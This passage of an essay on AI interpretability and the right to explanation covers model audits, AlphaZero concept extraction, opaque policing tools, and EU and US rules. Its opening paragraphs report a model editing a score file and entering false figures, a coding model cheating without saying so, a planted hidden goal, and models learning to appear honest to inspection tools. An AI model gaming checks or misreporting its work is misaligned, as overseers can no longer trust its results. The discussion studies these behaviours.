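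Anthropic also used the lens when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release. When asked to improve a system's performance score, the model edited the file that contained the score. The lens showed "realistic" as the model decided to make the edit and "manipulation" as it typed the false figures. The edit was already visible, so the lens added evidence only about the model's intent, and that evidence was fairly ambiguous. Anthropic thinks "realistic" probably meant that the model was trying to make the figures convincing, but someone who didn't know about the edit might have read the word quite differently.

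Handlers who expect drugs may see an alert where there is none, and researchers who expect deceit could likewise misread a list of words as evidence of it. A blind test is the remedy for both. Nanda describes a contest in which researchers at Anthropic trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked several teams to find it. Most teams succeeded, and one that could use a sparse autoencoder finished well ahead of the rest. One contest with a few teams can't show how often such tools would work, but repeating it with many models, some without a hidden goal, would measure the tools' sensitivity and specificity.

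The tools may also stop working if developers train models to look good through them. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Afterwards, words such as "honest" appeared in the lens even without interruptions, and the model behaved better. That is encouraging, but it also means training can change what the lens shows. If developers rewarded a model for those words, it could learn to produce them without behaving any better, just as the coding model learned to cheat without mentioning it.

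### How much to expect from this research

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that researchers will ever understand large models in detail. In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), they compare models to the weather, which meteorologists predict without tracking every molecule. They think it unlikely that anyone could compress terabytes of weights into an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. A summary of the general pattern would also leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

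Besides heat maps, they list several other methods that have disappointed. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence until researchers tried another set of texts. A Google DeepMind team spent months tracing how a model with 70 billion weights did one task, but the team's explanation fit the model less well when the format of the task changed slightly. In March 2025 the company made sparse autoencoders a lower priority after they did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

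This is a strong case against expecting a complete account of a large model, but a weaker one against looking for particular problems, since a doctor can find a broken bone without describing the whole body. Hendrycks and Hiscott favour studying patterns of activity across many neurons and using them to control a model's behaviour. Probes and the Jacobian lens also work with such patterns, so the disagreement about methods is narrower than the title of their article suggests. Their verdict that the returns have been "roughly nonexistent" looks too harsh given the contest and the work with the lens.

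Nanda's view falls between theirs and Amodei's. He once hoped that researchers might understand nearly everything important in a model, but now says that this "just hasn't worked out very well". He doesn't think interpretability can guarantee that a model is honest, because some deception could always be hidden in the part that nobody understands. He doesn't expect any other method to guarantee it either, and recommends combining several imperfect ones. He now thinks the field has a high chance of being moderately useful, whereas he once saw a low chance of something much bigger.

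### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People may also look inside a system to learn what it has discovered about its subject. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to extract some of AlphaZero's ideas and teach them to four grandmasters.

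Researchers searched AlphaZero's activations for patterns that distinguished its chosen plans from worse ones. They kept a pattern only if another AI system could learn it from examples and if activations from AlphaZero's own games captured it better than those from human games. For each remaining pattern, they collected positions in which it mattered.

The grandmasters first chose moves in a set of these positions. They then studied the same positions with AlphaZero's calculations, and finally chose moves in new positions based on the same concepts. The percentages that matched AlphaZero's choices, and the numbers of positions that these imply, were:

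| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% (0 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 2 | 33% (4 of 12) | 58% (7 of 12) |
| 3 | 25% (3 of 12) | 42% (5 of 12) |
| 4 | 38% (6 of 16) | 44% (7 of 16) |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 of 52 to 24 of 52. In one position, AlphaZero moved a bishop to a square where a pawn could chase it away. The grandmaster had moved the bishop straight to the square it would later retreat to. AlphaZero's detour, which looks like a waste of time, tempts the opponent to advance the pawn and so weaken the king's defences. In one line of play, this weakness lets AlphaZero give up its queen and still come out ahead. The grandmaster saw the point after studying the calculations and called the move "clever".

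The experiment was small and had no control group, so the second set of positions may have been easier. Schut and colleagues also counted a move as correct if AlphaZero had chosen it, so the grandmasters may partly have learned to imitate its style. But the grandmasters sometimes mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else, so the scores may understate what they had learned. Nanda calls the study the only example he knows of in which people extracted superhuman knowledge from a model, and says it took a lot of work.

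AlphaZero's results had already shown how well it plays, so nobody needed this study in order to rely on its moves. But the grandmasters learned something about chess that they could not have learned from a record of wins, and they could use it without the program and test it in their own games. Ophthalmologists gained something similar when they learned to tell male retinas from female ones.

### What developers could reasonably have to show

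People who say we must understand a model before deploying it may want a complete account of how it works, a search for particular faults, or an understanding of the subject it has mastered.

It would be unreasonable to require a complete account of a model's inner workings before deployment. Nobody has one for any large language model, so the requirement would rule them all out, even for tasks where anyone can check the answers. It would also rule out detection dogs and the drug lithium, because nobody fully understands how they work either.

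Searching for particular faults is more reasonable, especially where behavioural tests are weak. Suppose 10% of models have a certain hidden fault, and an inspection finds it in 80% of those models and wrongly reports it in 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 models, the inspection would clear 855 of the 900 without the fault and 20 of the 100 with it. A clean result therefore reduces the chance of the fault from 10% to about 2.3% (20 of 875). That reduction is useful, but it is nowhere near enough by itself if the fault could cause a catastrophe.

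The figures in this example are invented, and a developer would have to measure the real ones by planting faults. We would then rely on the inspection because of its record on faults that people had thought to plant, so inspection doesn't replace premise 2. But that record would be separate from the model's own, and inspection might still catch a model that had learned to recognise behavioural tests.

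It isn't sensible to require that people understand the subject before they deploy a system whose answers they can check, such as a chess program. Understanding matters more when people can't judge the work. If safety researchers could learn enough from a model to see for themselves why its plan would work, as the grandmaster saw why the bishop should take a detour, they would no longer have to rely on the model's record. So far nobody has shown that this is possible outside a few narrow tasks, and in the chess and retina studies the researchers already had a way to check the answers.

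## Decisions for which people are owed reasons

A system that never made a mistake could still help police search only some of the guilty, or help a hospital pursue an unfair aim. The strength of premise 2 therefore depends partly on what people do with the system's output. A good record doesn't settle what they should do, just as the patient could refuse chemotherapy even though the prediction was accurate.

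### The Contraband Detector

Brennan-Marquez (2017), in *Plausible Cause*, imagines a police tool called the Contraband Detector, which looks for homes that contain illegal weapons. It uses more than 100 facts about each home, and 80% of the homes it picks out contain such weapons. It displays an address, "285 Court St., Apt. 2L", and gives no reason. The officers don't know which facts mattered, so when they ask a judge for a warrant, the tool's 80% success rate is their only evidence.

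That is nearly twice the success rate of Payk's alerts in the field. Brennan-Marquez still thinks the judge should refuse. He argues that probable cause requires a plausible account of wrongdoing that explains the facts better than the best innocent account. Suppose police know that people were making drugs in 80% of the homes found to use ten times the normal amount of electricity. The person in one such home may be running computer servers, and Brennan-Marquez thinks police need some further fact to make drugs the better explanation.

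Brennan-Marquez finds support in *Ybarra v. Illinois* (1979). Police had a warrant to search a tavern whose owner they suspected of dealing heroin, and they searched the customers as well. They found heroin on Ventura Ybarra, but the Supreme Court held that his presence in the tavern did not justify searching him. Brennan-Marquez thinks the Court would have reached the same decision if a study had linked 51% of the tavern's afternoon customers to drugs. He may be right, but the Court had no such study, so it may simply have wanted better evidence.

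His arguments about what a success rate leaves out are stronger. The tool might rely on people's religion, politics or race, which would be troubling even if these predicted crime. It might also find only one kind of offender. Some people keep illegal weapons for street crime, and others refuse on principle to register their guns. If engineers trained the tool only on the first kind, every home it flagged could contain a weapon while the second group was never searched. And if it flagged 1,000 homes and police were sure to get a warrant for each, they could choose among them as they liked.

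Brennan-Marquez also describes a woman called Lyra, whose flat the police search without finding anything. In one version, they tell her that they suspected a gambling ring in the building and that neighbours had noticed a stream of visitors to her flat. (The visitors were guests at parties her brother threw there while she was away.) In the other, they can tell her only that a tool flagged the flat and that the tool is usually right. Lyra may be equally angry in both versions, but only the first gives her a claim she can dispute.

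Critics of the double standard point out that people can come up with their reasons after they decide. But a judge can still reject a reason that wouldn't justify the search even if it were true.

### Why he accepts drug dogs

Brennan-Marquez doesn't object to drug dogs, although no officer can explain how they smell drugs. An officer who sees a dog alert learns where to search, such as in a particular suitcase, and can look for signs that the dog has made a mistake. Since *Harris*, courts have usually accepted the alerts of dogs with good records, but one court rejected a well-trained dog's alert largely because of sweltering heat and unfamiliar circumstances. Police who have only an address from the Contraband Detector can't examine its alert in this way.

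He mentions another difference only in a footnote, though it may matter most for the dog argument. If a dog's alert is correct, there is usually no plausible innocent explanation for it. We don't know how a dog recognises cocaine, but we know what it is supposed to be responding to. "The dog smelled drugs in your suitcase" is a reason to search that suitcase, and the owner can challenge it by showing that the handler cued the dog. Nobody can offer a similar reason for searching 285 Court St. The law's acceptance of dogs is therefore weak support for relying on a system when people don't even know what it responds to.

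### A defence of the machines

In *A Mild Defense of Our New Machine Overlords*, Selbst (2017) replied that Brennan-Marquez had made his argument too easy by imagining a machine nobody can learn anything about. Police could ask the engineers what data they used. Testers could change one fact about a home and see how the result changed. The tool's estimate would also change as police gave it more facts, so it could take innocent explanations into account. If it had data on home servers, for instance, it could give a lower probability for the home with the large electricity bill.

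Selbst agrees that the law requires explanations, but thinks each one has to answer a particular question. To find out whether the tool discriminates by race, for example, testers can vary race and the facts that stand in for it. To decide whether to believe the tool, they can look at its past results. He argues that courts treat anonymous tips similarly, looking for signs that a tip is reliable without demanding a full account of how the tipster learned of the crime.

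He also rejects the idea that people like Lyra need to know in advance what will look suspicious. The law must tell people what is criminal, but if it also told them which innocent acts attract the police, people might stop doing them.

Selbst would nevertheless keep the judge, because a machine can use only the facts people have given it. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), drug agents stopped a man who had flown from Honolulu to Miami for two days and paid $2,100 for tickets from a roll of $20 bills. If Miami had been hosting the Super Bowl that weekend, a judge might have seen an innocent reason for the trip, but a system with no data on football would have missed it.

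This reply works well against a complete ban on opaque tools. If testers reran the tool with different facts about Lyra's flat and found that the visitors had made the difference, the police could tell her so. But testers can only test for what they think to ask about, and Brennan-Marquez wants a judge mainly because nobody can be sure in advance which values a case will involve. Since both writers reject "the data says so" as an explanation, in practice they disagree mostly about how much the police must find out before a judge signs.

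### What people can do with a reason

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues more generally in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people have a strong interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to put their case to those who make decisions about them and to pursue their own aims under the rules. This matters most in institutions that have power over people and that people can't realistically avoid, such as the state or the job market.

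Suppose a screening program rejects a job applicant because it has confused her with a convicted thief of the same name. Telling her, truthfully, that the program is right 99% of the time would not help her discover the mistake. She needs to know that the program found a conviction. Vredenburgh calls this a causal explanation and argues that people should also get a normative explanation of what justifies the rule itself, for example why an old conviction should count against someone applying for an office job.

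On this view an explanation has to be accurate as well as understandable. If the employer wrongly blamed the applicant's lack of experience, she might spend a year getting more and be rejected again because of the same false conviction. The argument applies much less to a woman having a mammogram, who mainly wants the scan read correctly.

Jon Rueda and colleagues make a related argument about medical resources in *"Just" accuracy?* (2022), partly in reply to Alex London. They accept that accurate predictions help hospitals do more good with scarce resources. But they think that when there are too few livers for everyone who needs a transplant, a fair procedure must also be open to scrutiny, free of bias and run by people who can answer for it. A patient denied a liver could not tell whether an opaque system met these conditions.

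Britain's scheme for donated livers shows how an allocation can be unfair even if every prediction is right. Since 2018 a published formula has ranked many patients by how much longer they could expect to live with a new liver than without one, but it counts only the next five years. Arvind Narayanan and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that this puts younger patients at a disadvantage, because if someone might live for another forty years, the formula leaves out the last thirty-five.

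Better predictions of five-year survival would not remove this problem, and counting errors would not reveal it. People could find it because the formula was public. If the hospital had used a neural network for the predictions, people could still have found the problem without understanding the network, as long as they knew what it was predicting and how the hospital used the result. So some of what Vredenburgh and Rueda want is compatible with an opaque system.

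### What a demand for reasons can cost

More accurate decisions protect people too. Suppose police search 1,000 homes flagged by the Contraband Detector, find weapons in 800 and disturb 200 innocent households. If warrants based on ordinary police reasoning are right 60% of the time, police would have to search about 1,333 homes to find as many weapons, and 533 of the households would be innocent. Insisting on reasons would therefore mean searching another 333 innocent households. Those households could get an explanation, but most would presumably prefer not to have been searched.

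Police could instead treat each address as a lead, and ask for a warrant only if they found other evidence. Suppose they found such evidence for 600 of the 800 homes with weapons and 20 of the 200 without. Compared with searching every address, requiring reasons would spare 180 innocent households a search but leave 200 homes with weapons unsearched.

These figures are invented, and Brennan-Marquez acknowledges that whether explanations raise or lower accuracy is an empirical question. Selbst cites evidence that people who overrule a formula because they know more about the case are wrong more often than right, so the officers might drop the wrong homes.

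How many extra errors we should accept in exchange for reasons depends on who suffers the errors and what the reasons achieve. Police could find more weapons by searching every home in the city, but the law already forbids this, so giving up some discoveries for the sake of reasons is consistent with the law. Extra deaths among patients are harder to justify. If an opaque predictor kept 20 more people alive for every 1,000 livers, a hospital that rejected it for being opaque would need a very good justification.

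The hospital could avoid much of this conflict by using the predictor within a public rule, showing patients the data it holds about them, and letting them appeal. They still wouldn't know why the system made a particular prediction, but that seems less bad than losing 20 lives.

### The case for a glass box

In *The Right to a Glass Box*, Garrett and Rudin (2024) argue that the criminal justice system can usually use models people understand without losing accuracy. As in Rudin's earlier work, they dispute the assumption that opaque models are more accurate. Criminal records are full of errors and gaps, which lawyers and judges can't notice in a calculation they can't follow. Some courts already use a readable alternative, the Public Safety Assessment, to help decide whether to release people before trial. It scores nine factors on a short worksheet.

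Garrett and Rudin therefore want a right to interpretable AI in all criminal cases. The government would have to justify any exception, which they expect it could rarely do. New York's highest court took the opposite approach in *People v. Wakefield* (2022), when it allowed proprietary software for analysing mixtures of DNA. The court accepted that the developer had taken part in many of the studies supporting the software but thought, in reasoning close to premise 2, that the evidence of reliability answered much of the concern.

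New York City's medical examiner used its own software to analyze DNA mixtures. After a federal judge ordered the office to disclose the source code, problems with accuracy came to light and the city stopped using the software. In 2019 a state judge called the software a "black box" and cited estimates that the chance of a wrong conclusion could exceed 50% when a sample contained DNA from four or more people.

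This is good evidence against secrecy, but weaker evidence that every model must be simple enough to follow. Garrett and Rudin distinguish a transparent model, whose formula outsiders can see, from an interpretable one, whose workings people can understand. Disclosure and independent testing might have been enough to expose the faulty DNA software. Garrett and Rudin's claim about accuracy is more convincing for predictions from age and criminal record than for facial recognition, where a right to an interpretable model might still reduce accuracy somewhat.

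### What current rules require

Some rules require reasons and others require evidence that a system works:

| Rule | Reasons | Proof of reliability |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 13 | Enough for the organisation using the system to interpret its output | Accuracy figures in the instructions |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Enough for a human overseer to interpret and overrule it | No |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Yes, for the person affected | No |
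| EU data protection law, as applied in C-203/22 | Yes, for the person affected | No |
| US test for software that advises clinicians | Yes, for the clinician | Often, if the software fails the test |
| Proposed US Federal Rule of Evidence 707 | No | Yes |

The first two articles cover high-risk systems, which include many used in credit scoring, hiring and policing. Under Article 13, developers must make these systems transparent enough for organisations such as banks to use them properly. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and stop it. Neither article entitles a bank's customer to an explanation.

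Under Article 86 of the EU AI Act, a person can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of a decision based on most kinds of high-risk AI system if it significantly affects her and she thinks it has harmed her health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanations must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article does not expressly require anyone to trace the calculation through a network, so a company may be able to comply while using an opaque system. Article 15 also requires an appropriate level of accuracy, so an explanation doesn't excuse a system that performs badly.

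The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the deadlines for high-risk systems are now later. Articles 13 and 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by other EU safety laws. Article 86 is in a separate chapter and was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. It covers only high-risk systems, so people may get little use from it until the rules for those systems apply.

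The General Data Protection Regulation already gives Europeans a right to an explanation of significant decisions made entirely by automated means. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The EU Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the credit agency had used the customer's data. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

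The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. Even if the system is opaque, a company can find this out by running it again with, say, a higher income. The answer would be true, but there would probably be other true answers. If a different postcode would also have changed the result, the company might prefer to mention only income. A company can't refuse to explain just by claiming a trade secret. It has to show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

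American law on medical software lets developers choose, to some extent, between giving reasons and giving evidence. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises clinicians from regulation as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must let clinicians "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) revised its guidance in January 2026, but this condition still applies because it is in the statute.

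An opaque system that fails the test can still be legal, but the FDA may regulate it as a device and require evidence of how it performs. Software that analyses medical images is a device however clear its explanations are. The evidence may be fairly modest, since manufacturers bring many devices to market by showing that they are about as safe and effective as an older product. A patient could therefore have neither an explanation her doctor can check nor evidence as good as the Swedish breast-screening trial.

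Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 comes closest to the dog argument. Courts already require expert witnesses to use sufficient data and reliable methods, and to apply those methods reliably to the case. According to National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the proposal would extend these requirements to machine output presented without an expert, except output from simple instruments such as thermometers. Developers would probably have to disclose error rates, training data and validation studies, according to National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026). They would not have to explain each output in terms a juror could follow.

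The rule isn't in force and may never be. It drew more than 70 written comments, according to Mondaq's *Federal Evidence Rulemaking On AI Hits Pause*. Some critics feared that it would cover routine evidence such as location data, or that only rich litigants could afford the experts it would require. The advisory committee declined to advance the rule in May 2026, and in June the committee above it sent the rule back for more work. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are moving towards shelving the project.

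Even if the judiciary adopted Rule 707, the rule would not settle what to do about 285 Court St., because the Federal Rules of Evidence mostly don't apply when a judge decides whether to issue a search warrant.
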